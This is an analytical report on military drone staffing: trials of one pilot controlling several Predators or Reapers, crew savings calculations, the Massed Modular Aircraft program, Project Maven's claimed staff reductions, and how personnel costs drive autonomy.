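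| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | A fighter pilot, who also flies the fighter | Two, in a 2023 planning assumption | Flights alongside crewed aircraft |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | One operator | A mixed fleet, no fixed number | Live tests, with results still to come |
| Massed Modular Aircraft | One operator | "One-to-many", no fixed number | Nothing yet |

Most of the public evidence comes from press releases by the armed forces or the manufacturers. A planner can learn from them what a system is meant to let a pilot do, but much less about how well pilots did it.

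### One pilot and four Predators

The first flights took place over southern Nevada. One pilot controlled two Predators on September 12 and 13 and four on September 14 and 15, according to the U.S. Air Force release *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The release gives no year, but Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, dated the start of testing to September 2005. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so five people instead of eight controlled the four aircraft.

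In an attack, the pilot would engage the target with one Predator while the other three flew nearby on standby. Their sensor operators could keep collecting video, but the pilot they shared would be busy. If one of the three developed a fault or its sensor operator found a second target, that aircraft would have to wait or go to another pilot.

*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis for the Air Force Institute of Technology, described a prototype control station with a workstation for a second pilot. An on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft there in an emergency or a fast-changing situation. The squadron would have to keep that pilot available, and the pilot might join an attack without having watched the target.

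Lt. Gen. Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, described a similar division of work in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*. One Air Force console at Creech let a pilot handle four Predators. Hoffman said that sensor operators could do simple jobs such as monitoring a site, and that the pilot could easily take over for an airstrike. A sensor operator could then spend hours watching people the pilot had barely seen. Under the Air Force's 2023 Reaper manual, by contrast, the pilot is left alone in quiet periods.

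Dumboski reported that the Predator system became operational in March 2006, with a first mission over Iraq. By July, pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron had progressed from flying one aircraft to flying three at once, and the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Lt. Col. Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, valued the extra flights per pilot and per control station because the squadron could have only a limited number of stations.

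The two releases are weak evidence of how well the pilots coped. Lt. Col. Steven Tanner, the test unit's commander, said its pilots were impressed with the awareness the system gave them, but the unit had not yet evaluated the system's value in operations. Dumboski repeated the remark the following July. The testers planned to finish in November 2005 and then advise senior leaders on whether the system was viable. Anyone considering a similar station should ask the Air Force for that advice.

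### Why crews kept to one aircraft

In May 2009 the Air Force still used one crew and one control station for each Predator. Gen. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and said that one crew could fly several aircraft, SatNews (2009) reported. Ten years later Darren Moe, a director at General Atomics, told Janes that the company had developed a multi-aircraft control system several years earlier "but it was not adopted". He may have meant the 2005 station or a later version. Host (2019), in *AFA 2019*, did not report why the system was not adopted.

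Neither Schwartz nor Moe explained the decision, but one reason may be that the Air Force put better cameras ahead of automation. When a reporter asked Schwartz whether the service would embrace the automation a pilot would need to fly several aircraft, he said the question was what to install first. With troops going through doors and windows, he said, "You put sensors on first."

Another likely reason is that a pilot could not easily share attention among aircraft once something happened. McGrogan and Schneider built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks and checked it with North Dakota Air National Guard pilots. They judged that performance might suffer over long periods if the workload score was above 60. With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the simulated pilot's score stayed below 60 and was below 25 for 91 percent of the time. With four, it was above 60 for 21 percent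 of the time, or about 38 minutes of a three-hour shift.

Quiet missions were easier. When the researchers added events that needed an active response, the score regularly passed 100 because tasks overlapped and the pilot had so much communication to handle. They left out cases with more than two such events at once because the workload was too high to be practical.

The model assumed that every aircraft had a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator who normally performed perfectly, which makes its results optimistic. It also assumed that the pilot did every assigned task, which makes them pessimistic, because a real pilot would probably put off some tasks or pass an aircraft to someone else. The difference between two and four aircraft on quiet missions is more useful to a staffing officer than the exact scores, and it supports trying two first.

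Shift changes add to the work. Machuca (2012), in *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, another Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, cited an estimate that handovers could take up to 10 percent of a pilot's mission time with one aircraft. That is up to 18 minutes of a three-hour shift, so a pilot who took over four aircraft one after another could need more than an hour. Machuca designed a handover for the intelligence coordinator that took as little as a third of the time in simulation, but did not redesign the pilot's or the sensor operator's.

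Both theses appeared years after the first trial, so they explain why multi-aircraft control was difficult but not what Air Force leaders decided. The leaders had good reason to want it, because pilots were scarce and Predator and Reaper patrols had grown from 11 in 2007 to 33 in 2009, by SatNews's count. The most likely explanation is that squadrons could not predict which hours would be quiet and so could not plan shifts around them.

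The Air Force kept the idea in its plans. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) described a successor to the Reaper by 2020, flown from stations that could control several aircraft. Planners expected automation to handle take-off, landing and transit first and quiet missions soon after, and they foresaw a single operator monitoring a swarm. In 2026 the Air Force was still looking for the Reaper's successor.

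During the crew shortage of 2015, Lt. Gen. Otto suggested making crews smaller instead of giving them more aircraft. He said that with a redesigned control station, one person could manage both the aircraft and its sensors on some missions (The World, 2015). Four aircraft would then have four people at the controls, one for each aircraft and one fewer in total than in the 2005 trial. But each operator would have to fly the aircraft and watch its sensors at the same time, and the Air Force's 2023 manual still required a second person for any use of the laser.

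### General Atomics' routine missions

On August 28, 2019, General Atomics demonstrated software called Multi-Mission Control in a live flight with an older and a newer model of its own Reaper. Host, citing a company statement, reported that the software let one pilot control several Reapers in transit and on routine surveillance, using a simplified screen and a lightweight hand controller.

General Atomics was claiming less than Air Force officers had in 2005. Tanner had said the Predator station could bring "concentrated Predator firepower" to a changing battlefield. The company offered its software for the parts of a patrol when nobody expects to fire.

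A routine patrol can still turn into an attack. Another crew would then have to take over either the aircraft involved or all the others, and would need a free control station and enough time for a briefing. Host reported no practice handover of this kind, and didn't give the length of the flight or the number of aircraft one pilot controlled at once. The demonstration is evidence that the software worked with real aircraft, but a squadron could not use it to decide how many aircraft to give each crew.

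General Atomics demonstrated a second program, Metis, on the same flight. Troops and analysts use it to request surveillance and receive the results through a web page. Metis could reduce the communication that overloaded the pilot in McGrogan and Schneider's model, but it might also remove some of the conversation through which crews learn what the troops they support are trying to do.

More than four years after the flight, Air Force Special Operations Command still wanted to replace the standard of one aircraft per crew.

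### Three Reapers for half an hour

On December 6, 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator from the 27th Special Operations Wing in New Mexico flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. Maj. Lindsay Scott, who led work on autonomy at Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that other crews launched and landed the aircraft from ordinary control stations. Between launch and landing, the two-person crew took control of each aircraft through a new system, the AFSOC RPA Control Suite. They moved the aircraft's circling patterns, climbed and descended, and operated the cameras to simulate a surveillance mission.

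The flight tested the handover to the new system and basic control of the aircraft. Scott did not mention a target, a simulated attack or a failure for the crew to deal with. Half an hour is much shorter than a shift, so the crew had little time to get tired or bored, or to lose track of one aircraft while studying another.

Published accounts disagree on how many people controlled the three Reapers. SOFREP's *Unmanned, Unlimited*, an enthusiastic article that credits General Atomics as a partner, describes a single crew member controlling all three. Scott's account, which describes a pilot and a sensor operator, is more reliable because it came from the command itself. The two may describe the same flight, since Col. Trey Olman of the command told SOFREP that a single workstation controlled the aircraft. The difference matters for staffing because a single operator would halve the crew.

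Olman told SOFREP that the flight was the first demonstration of one workstation controlling several aircraft. It could only have been the first for his command, because the Predator pilots in Nevada had done it 18 years earlier with more aircraft. But the 2023 crew had one sensor operator for three aircraft, while each Predator had its own sensor operator. With one person steering three cameras, somebody has to decide which places to watch less closely.

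Six days later the wing launched two small drones, both Altius-600s, from a Reaper in flight. The Altius-600 can carry sensors, relay communications or serve as a weapon that circles until it attacks. The wing added a crew member to control the drones, so three people were responsible for three aircraft.

Both flights were part of a five-phase plan called Adaptive Airborne Enterprise. In the first phase, crews move to lighter control stations that can work from a home base, a city or the back of another aircraft. In the second, one crew flies several Reapers, and in the third, one crew flies several types of drone, from hand-launched models up to the Reaper. In the fourth, a crew would control formations from mobile or remote sites. The fifth would create new units that combine drones with ground troops and cyber and space operators. The command had begun the first three phases by the time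 of the flights.

Lt. Gen. Tony Bauernfeind, who led the command, wanted to use fewer people. "It takes over 150 personnel or Airmen to maintain a single MQ-9 orbit," he said. Most of those people do not sit at the controls, so the method tested in the December flights could save only a small part of that number. Scott planned further demonstrations for the following summer, in which the aircraft would do more by themselves and the crew would pass control to a team on the ground. She said the system would need extensive planning, engineering and networking.

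### Fighter pilots and mixed fleets

The Air Force's 2009 plan described a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that would accompany a crewed one and carry extra weapons for it. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is now building such aircraft. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, assumed two per fighter in estimating how many the service would need. A pilot directing two would also be flying the fighter, so the two-to-one ratio understates the pilot's work compared with a Reaper pilot's.

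Defense Daily reported that in June 2026 the Air Force selected General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A for further development, the stage before full production. The Air Force wants 500 such aircraft by 2032. The first version is for air-to-air combat, in which the pilot must identify another aircraft. An operator watching a village must decide whether the people beside a truck are civilians, so even a successful test would be little evidence of how well one operator could watch several villages.

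The most realistic trial so far took place at Creech in July 2026. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reported that an FQ-44A prototype flew several sorties over multiple days, some alongside crewed aircraft. Airmen refueled and relaunched it and loaded it with inert missiles. Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which tests new systems independently of the offices that buy them, observed and collected data.

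The exercise can therefore be called an official test with more justification than General Atomics' 2019 flight, but the Air Force's statement was mostly about work on the ground and operating from scattered bases. It did not include a ratio of aircraft to pilots or any measure of how well pilots supervised the aircraft. Anduril also told reporters that it had been testing its prototype alongside the F-35 fighter. That is a manufacturer's claim, and it doesn't establish whether the F-35's pilot directed the prototype.

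The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software meant to let one operator direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, opened a competition for it in January 2026. According to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the prizes total up to $100 million, and companies go through increasingly difficult rounds that eliminate those that fail.

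Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then the group's director, wanted commanders to give orders in plain language, stating the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities. He also required that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement did not specify how many vehicles each operator would control.

Companies have since begun live testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with a range of vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

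Those two measures would not establish whether an operator meets Donovan's requirement. The Wing pilots supervising simulated delivery drones had a low workload, but most still responded late or not at all to worsening weather. An orchestrator could reduce workload by having software choose vehicles and routes, but this could leave the operator knowing less about each vehicle. Evaluators could check this by stopping a trial without warning and asking the operator what each vehicle is doing and why.

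### Replacing the lost Reapers

Defense Daily reported in September 2026 that the Air Force had lost at least 45 Reapers in the Middle East, including in the war against Iran, and had 135 left. If the fleet did not otherwise change, these losses cut it by a quarter from 180, the minimum the Air Force wants. Sandboxx's *Air Force wants to replace the MQ-9 Reaper with drone swarms* put the losses against Iran alone at as many as 30.

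Buying more Reapers would be difficult because General Atomics closed the production line in 2025. The company still makes a larger successor, the MQ-9B, but Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said it was expensive to lose. Lt. Gen. Chris Niemi told reporters that replacing the lost aircraft would take years, according to Janes. He expected to buy few MQ-9Bs on the current budget and added, "I can't buy an MMA today."

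The Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA) is the planned replacement for the Reaper. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to design drones that could be bought in large numbers, on the assumption that some will be lost (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Air Force expects to pay at most $10 million for each, before mission equipment. General Atomics puts a basic Reaper at about $16 million, and the Air Force says a fully equipped one can cost up to $50 million.

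In its notice *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit asks for "a one-to-many operator-to-UAS control ratio". It gives no number and lists the ratio among the secondary attributes, below low cost, payload, range and ease of upgrading. Companies may trade many of the listed attributes against one another, so a design that still needs one operator per aircraft could win.

The aircraft must also be able to carry video cameras and do the Reaper's present missions, which included many attacks in 2026. Wilsbach said that Reapers hit more than 800 targets in the operation against Iran. That would be about 21 a day over the 38 days of the main campaign. Every public demonstration of one crew flying several Reapers has covered only transit or surveillance. A force that used those flights to decide how many aircraft to give each crew would be planning for frequent strikes while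 relying on evidence from flights that involved none.

Cheaper aircraft may make it look safer than it is to give each crew more of them, because a commander who is willing to lose aircraft can accept less attention to each one. But a missile is just as dangerous to people on the ground whether the aircraft that fires it cost $10 million or $50 million. A planner should therefore set one limit on the number of aircraft per crew for flying and a stricter one for using weapons.

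The schedule leaves little time to test this. The July notice requires a prototype to fly within 21 months of a contract award and 20 aircraft to be ready for operations in fiscal 2031. If the award comes at the end of 2026, the prototype could fly as late as September 2028. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of 500 aircraft by 2032.

If the Air Force flew those 500 aircraft in continuous patrols, with four aircraft and ten crews per patrol, it could sustain 125 patrols and would need 1,250 pilots. That is nearly as many as the 1,320 active-duty pilots it had for remotely piloted aircraft in September 2019. It may instead use many of the new aircraft in short, massed attacks, which would need fewer crews over a year but far more operators at once.

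## Working out how many people multi-aircraft control saves

Each combat line takes ten pilots and about 170 people in all. If one pilot flies four aircraft, each on a different line, the ten pilots who used to cover one line can cover four, or 2.5 pilots per line. If every aircraft keeps its own sensor operators, this saves 7.5 people per line, about 4 percent of the team. Over 60 lines, it saves 450 pilots out of 10,200 people.

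Even a 4 percent saving can attract a service that is short of pilots. The Air Force lacked 260 active-duty pilots in 2015 and 332 in 2019, so cutting 450 posts would have closed the gap in either year without training any extra pilots. At the 30 percent annual loss rate its officials assumed, the service would also have had 135 fewer pilots to replace each year. In its 2021 brief, CSIS called operators the "most expensive and scale-limiting component of labor" in remotely crewed systems.

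The pilot shortage is a better argument for multi-aircraft control than the savings. CSIS cited estimates that training an RPA pilot costs 95 percent less than training a pilot for crewed aircraft, so removing an RPA pilot's post saves less than removing one in a fighter squadron. Multi-aircraft control also would not have helped with the shortage of sensor operators, which stood at 358 in the Air Force in 2019.

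### Changing the assumptions

The table applies different assumptions to the same 60 lines.

| Arrangement | People saved per line | Share of the team | Saved over 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot for four aircraft, sensor operators stay | 7.5 | 4.4% | 450 |
| The same, with a standby pilot for every four lines | 5 | 2.9% | 300 |
| One pilot and one sensor operator for four aircraft | 15 | 8.8% | 900 |
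| The same, with a standby crew for every four lines | 10 | 5.9% | 600 |
| One pilot for four aircraft, in transit only | About 1 | 0.6% | 63 |

Standby pilots, who take over aircraft when an attack begins, reduce the basic saving by a third, because keeping one standby seat filled around the clock takes ten pilots. Barnes, then a strategist at a Reaper group, proposed a similar division of work in *Refocusing Reapers* in 2022. For operations in unfamiliar areas, he wanted a separate group of crews to plan the use of weapons, rehearse in simulators and stay on call while others flew.

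Standby crews can train while they wait, so the force does not lose all of their time. Sharing one standby pilot among 12 lines would raise the saving from 300 to 400, but if two of those lines needed help at the same time, nobody would be free to help the second.

Removing sensor operators doubles the saving but leaves one person steering four cameras. The 900 people saved would still be less than a tenth of the force.

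The transit-only figure is based on Deptula's 70 transit pilots for 50 patrols, which scales to 84 pilots for 60 patrols. If each pilot controlled four aircraft, 21 would be enough. Transit is the safest time to give a pilot several aircraft, but aircraft spend too little time in transit for this to save many people.

The force also has to pay for control stations and software. Suppose that a pilot's post costs $250,000 a year, including training, and that the new equipment costs $500 million to buy and $50 million a year to maintain. These are assumptions that a planner would need to replace with real prices. Removing 450 posts would save $112.5 million a year, or $62.5 million after maintenance, which would repay the purchase in eight years. If the force kept standby pilots, repayment would take 20 years. If operators controlled several aircraft only in transit, the posts removed would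 save less than $16 million a year, which would not cover maintenance.

If each station controlled several aircraft, the force could also buy fewer stations, which would shorten those times. But standby crews need stations too, and a squadron that wants to be able to return to one aircraft per crew in an emergency has to keep enough stations for all its crews.

### The Air Force's own estimates

Air Force planners made a more cautious calculation but expressed the result in a way that makes the saving look larger. In a July 2009 briefing on the service's plans, *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, Deptula (2009) presented these numbers for 50 Reaper patrols.

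| Arrangement | Pilots on patrols | Pilots for transit | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft per pilot | 500 | 70 | 570 | |
| Multi-aircraft control, expected in 2012 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 56% |
| The same, with half the patrols automated, no date | 150 | 0 | 150 | 64% in the briefing, 74% by arithmetic |

The planners assumed that one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, but they allowed five pilots per patrol instead of 2.5. Each station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with the rest of its capacity kept free for a surge. This left some spare capacity for dealing with problems, as long as commanders did not use it for a third patrol.

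The 56 percent is a share of the pilots flying patrols and transit, although the slide's title refers to "manpower savings". At 170 people per patrol plus the 70 transit pilots, the whole force would be 8,570 people, and removing 320 pilots would reduce it by less than 4 percent. The full plan, which the U.S. Air Force had issued two months earlier, listed a requirement of about 1,650 pilots in a force of nearly 15,000 for all Air Force drones. The same 320 pilots are 19 percent of those pilots and 2 percent of that force.

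The largest error is in the figure for the most automated arrangement. Removing 420 of 570 pilots saves 74 percent of them, but the briefing put the saving at 64 percent and gave no calculation to explain it. The arrangement would also have given some pilots far more than four aircraft each. Twenty-five pilots would monitor 25 automated patrols, but with ten pilots needed to staff each seat, only two or three would be on duty at a time, each watching about ten patrols.

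The Air Force expected multi-aircraft control in 2012, but ten years later Barnes still described its plans for large drones in terms of one crew per aircraft. He also reported that many Reaper crews had struggled to accept automatic checklists, take-off and landing. If planners cut posts on the date the software is due, units may have to fly for years without the people or the software.

### Automating the analysis

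Reducing the number of analysts could save more people than multi-aircraft control, because there are more analysts than pilots. The 2009 plan included about 5,300 analysts, more than three times the number of pilots. Cutting one in ten would have removed 530 posts, compared with 320 from multi-aircraft control. The Air Force recognized this and wanted its laboratories to develop automated analysis.

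The best-known attempt is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Mande and Allen explain the method in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer-vision models scan live video and satellite images for objects that resemble those in their training data. The software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Analysts who once spent their time counting vehicles or people now mostly check the computer's count.

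Maven Smart System is a broader platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. It puts the detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, send the proposed strike for approval and look at the damage afterwards. The Pentagon's chief digital officer said staff had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

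Detection could reduce staff by letting one analyst cover more video, and the shared map could do so by removing clerical work. Neither settles the hardest judgments. At Uruzgan, the crew and the screeners could both see people around the vehicles, but they disagreed about whether some were children.

Detection can also fail when conditions change. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. At that level, checking labels may take longer than watching the video. Soldiers who used the system in exercises switched off algorithms when they noticed worse results. A force that has cut its analysts to the number it needs when the software works well will have too few when it doesn't, so it should staff the cell for the work that remains when the software is off.

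### The claim that 20 people replaced 2,000

The most ambitious claim about Maven concerns targeting staff, who choose targets and assign weapons to them. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) wrote that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many considered the most efficient in US military history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

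Probasco did not measure this herself; her team was studying how the army and its contractors had built the system. They interviewed soldiers, officials and company staff between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise. The study gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the time taken to strike each one or something else. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without that definition.

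The comparison also sets the 20 members of one cell against 2,000 people whose work benefited another. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the 2003 cell as part of a larger air operations center on the Arabian Peninsula. The 2,000 may well be the staff of that center, many of whom would have had other duties. A fair comparison would count either only the members of each cell or everyone who contributed to each.

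Counting everyone would raise the corps's number considerably. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and engineers from some of them worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Other contractors managed the software and tested it continuously. In a war, a targeting cell also depends on people who compile target lists, record protected sites, match weapons to targets and give legal advice. Probasco did not say whether the 20 included any of them.

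The work also differed. The corps was practicing, in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was watching an area of roughly 500 by 700 miles, with civilians in it, during an invasion. An exercise can show that a small team can pass a target through the system quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the team would notice a mistake about who is in a building.

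Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. By that rough estimate, if software did all the collecting, each analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis. Even this extreme case falls far short of the hundredfold gain implied by the claim of 20 people replacing 2,000.

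Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a smaller gain. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, he said a classified study found that planning a campaign as large as the Iraq war took a tenth as many people with Palantir's system. On that estimate, 200 people would replace 2,000. Planning a war is a different task from running a targeting cell, so both claims could be true, but they come from people close to the program and the public can't check them.

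Repetition has made the original claim sound firmer. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance wrote that the corps had achieved comparable efficiency "with only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000", which describes supporting staff as soldiers whom the software replaced. CSIS quoted Probasco's wording in 2026 as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but added no new measurement.

Even if the claim is correct, the software is expensive. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven Smart System and a related program, the Joint Fires Network. At the assumed $250,000 per post, removing 1,980 people from a cell would save about $495 million a year, so covering the request would take the same cut in nearly five cells. The Pentagon has other reasons to buy the software, but a planner who counts the posts as savings should also count what the software costs.

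### What the war with Iran adds

The war that began in February 2026 was the largest test so far, but it produced almost no evidence about staffing, only about output. CSIS reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it called a tenfold increase over what had been possible before. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reported that Adm. Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said the campaign had doubled the scale of the opening strikes on Iraq in 2003. The 2003 force did not have Maven, so if Cooper was comparing numbers of targets, the gain over that campaign was much less than tenfold.

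The pace then fell. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A book reviewer in The Spectator argued that the opening burst came more from prewar planning than from software, and that the later pace was roughly the same as in Iraq in 2003. He thought logistics and tired crews still limited the pace. If he is right, faster targeting adds little unless there are more aircraft and people to carry out the strikes.

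Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. No public account gives the number of people in the targeting cells, so evidence from the war does not confirm the 20-person claim. CSIS reported an unnamed official's estimate that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But a cell can work faster without losing any staff, so these estimates don't show how many people were saved.

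Working faster also leaves each person less time to check a target. Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor described the building as a former military site. Public accounts don't establish whether old information, the software or too few people caused the mistake, but checking a building's current use takes staff time.

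### Fewer people or more work

Software that makes each person more productive lets a force do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. General Kwast told reporters in 2018 that the Air Force was planning for both, with "more ISR [intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance] for less people, for less money". Most of the evidence so far is of increased work rather than reduced staffing.

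Commanders used new remotely piloted aircraft patrols as fast as they arrived, and when automatic landing freed a training squadron, the Air Force sent it into combat. Better software such as Maven can likewise add coverage before it removes any posts, because some drone video had gone unwatched for lack of analysts. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimated about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months.

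That doesn't rule out reductions elsewhere. Some users may have moved from older systems that needed more people, and CSET argues that similar software could plan air missions and ammunition deliveries with less manpower. But CSET's claim is a forecast, and no unit's staffing tables from before and after Maven, for the same amount of work, are public yet.

Extra demand for patrols can easily cancel the saving. If one pilot flew four aircraft, each patrol would still need 162.5 people, so three additional patrols would use up all the posts saved on the first 60. Restoring the five patrols that commanders gave up in 2015 would take more than 800 people, nearly twice the saving.

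## Judging how far personnel costs push militaries towards autonomy

Many analysts expect personnel costs to push armed forces towards autonomy, although commanders have usually used the savings from automation to fly more patrols. A volunteer force has to offer pay that competes with civilian jobs, as well as health care and pensions. According to the labor-substitution thesis, if these costs rise faster than the price of machines, a force on a limited budget can afford fewer people each year and will buy autonomous systems to do their work. The thesis depends on relative costs, so it can hold even when pay is flat, provided that machines get cheaper.

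US law links military pay to civilian wages. According to *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a Congressional Research Service note on the annual defense policy bill, basic pay rises automatically each year with the Employment Cost Index, a government measure of employers' labor costs. The president and Congress can set a different figure.

### Where the argument comes from

Work and Brimley (2014) made the best-known version of this argument in *20YY*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They argued that the rising costs of personnel and of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles would shrink the force, and that uncrewed systems could make up for the lost numbers. Weisgerber (2014), in the Defense News article *Think Tank*, made explicit that the argument depended on personnel costs rising while defense spending fell. Robert Work, who ran CNAS, became deputy defense secretary later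 in 2014, and CNAS has since called the study the intellectual foundation of his "third offset strategy", a plan to keep the US military's technological lead.

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley gives a different reason in *Democratic Militarism*. He argues that a democracy's average voter finds war more acceptable when few lives are lost and richer taxpayers cover most of the bill. A force that relies heavily on equipment meets both conditions, even if the equipment costs more than the soldiers it replaces. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* reports opinion data from several democracies that fit this theory.

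Buying machines is only one way to shield voters. Caverley writes that France increased its force in Algeria from 180,000 soldiers in 1955 to 450,000 in 1957, while annual spending on the war rose about eightfold. Spending per soldier therefore more than tripled, but France also exempted much of its middle class from service and recruited Algerians for most of the units that controlled the countryside.

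Caverley's argument helps explain why a democracy would replace a bomber crew over enemy territory with a remote crew in Nevada, but it explains much less about why the democracy would then reduce the Nevada crew, who are in little danger. The reason for that second step has to be pay, a shortage of people or something that happens in combat.

The earlier example of multi-aircraft control illustrates the price effect, where the calculated savings from removing 450 pilot posts paid for the equipment in eight years.

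| Change to the example | Years to repay |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Each post costs 10% more | 6.8 |
| Equipment and maintenance cost 10% less | 6.7 |
| Equipment and maintenance cost twice as much | 80 |

Cheaper software strengthens the case for automation about as much as more expensive pilots do. A software cost overrun could cancel the effect of many years of rising pay, so a planner who expects personnel costs to justify automation should check the supplier's price first.

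### What a service member costs

The cost of each US service member rose steeply, but most of the rise came before 2011. CBO's *Military Compensation* (2023) found that compensation per member, adjusted for inflation, grew slowly from the end of the draft in 1973 to the mid-1990s. It then grew 70 percent between 1999 and 2011. It would have grown 29 percent if it had followed the pay of the Pentagon's civilian employees. Costs leveled off around 2010 and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, when Congress capped spending.

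Other estimates of the increase differ because they cover different years and benefits. Work and Brimley gave 57 percent after inflation for fiscal 2001 to 2012, or 4.2 percent a year. For the same years, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Rapid Growth in U.S. Military Personnel Costs* (2019) gave 42 percent. In that report, the total cost of personnel rose 43 percent while the active-duty force grew by less than 1 percent, so almost all of the increase came from a higher cost per person.

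Air Force Times' *Drastic changes to military pay, benefits needed to meet rising personnel costs* (2021), citing a CSIS study, reports that troop numbers fell by more than 64 percent between 1952 and 2016 while total personnel spending rose 110 percent, so each person cost nearly six times as much. This is the strongest evidence for the thesis because it spans both the draft and the volunteer force. But 1952 was in the middle of the Korean War, when the force was unusually large and full of poorly paid draftees.

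Work and Brimley's forecast turned out to be wrong. They warned that personnel could take 46 percent of the defense budget by fiscal 2021, up from 34 percent in 2012, even if the cost of each member grew by only 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, the share would have reached about 43 percent after nine years in a flat budget, and a shrinking budget could have accounted for the rest of the increase. Instead, the cost per member stopped growing and the budget later rose.

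| Year | What the figure covers | Share of the defense budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Military compensation | 34% |
| 2024 | Military compensation | 27% |
| 2026 request | Military personnel accounts, $195 billion of $961 billion | 20% |
| 2027 request | Military personnel accounts, $205 billion of $1.5 trillion | 14% |

The first two rows come from CBO's 2023 study, and the 2026 amounts come from CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (2026). For 2027, the personnel request comes from CRS and the total from the White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026). The last two rows leave out most health care, so the fall after 2024 looks larger than it was. CBO attributed the decline from 1980 to 2024 to a smaller force. The cost of each service member still rose, and CRS cites a CBO estimate that in the 2026 budget it was 4.1 times what it was in 1970, in real terms.

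The thesis also includes long-term benefits, but the Pentagon does not pay for many of them. In the 2024 request, the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for $321 billion of the $551 billion planned for military compensation. An Air Force planner who replaces a pilot with software can't spend any of that money on the next aircraft. The Treasury might save some of it decades later, so the incentive is stronger for the government as a whole than for the officials who choose the equipment.

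### Pay raises and recruits since 2022

Five annual raises from 2022 to 2026 increased basic pay by about 23 percent in total, though prices rose too. Task & Purpose lists raises of 2.7 percent in 2022, 4.6 percent in 2023, 5.2 percent in 2024 and 4.5 percent in 2025, and CRS gives 3.8 percent for 2026. The most junior enlisted members received an extra 10 percent in April 2025, which brings their total to about 35 percent.

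For 2027 the president proposed raises of 7 percent for junior enlisted members, 6 percent for most others and 5 percent for senior officers, compared with an automatic raise of 3.6 percent. In Federal News Network's *DoD seeks to boost pay while cutting incentives, relocation funds in 2027* (2026), Todd Harrison, who wrote the 2021 CSIS brief and is now at the American Enterprise Institute, said the raise would exceed civilian wage growth by the widest margin since fiscal 1982. He saw no need for it because neither pay nor recruiting had fallen behind, and he warned that the cost would compound every year.

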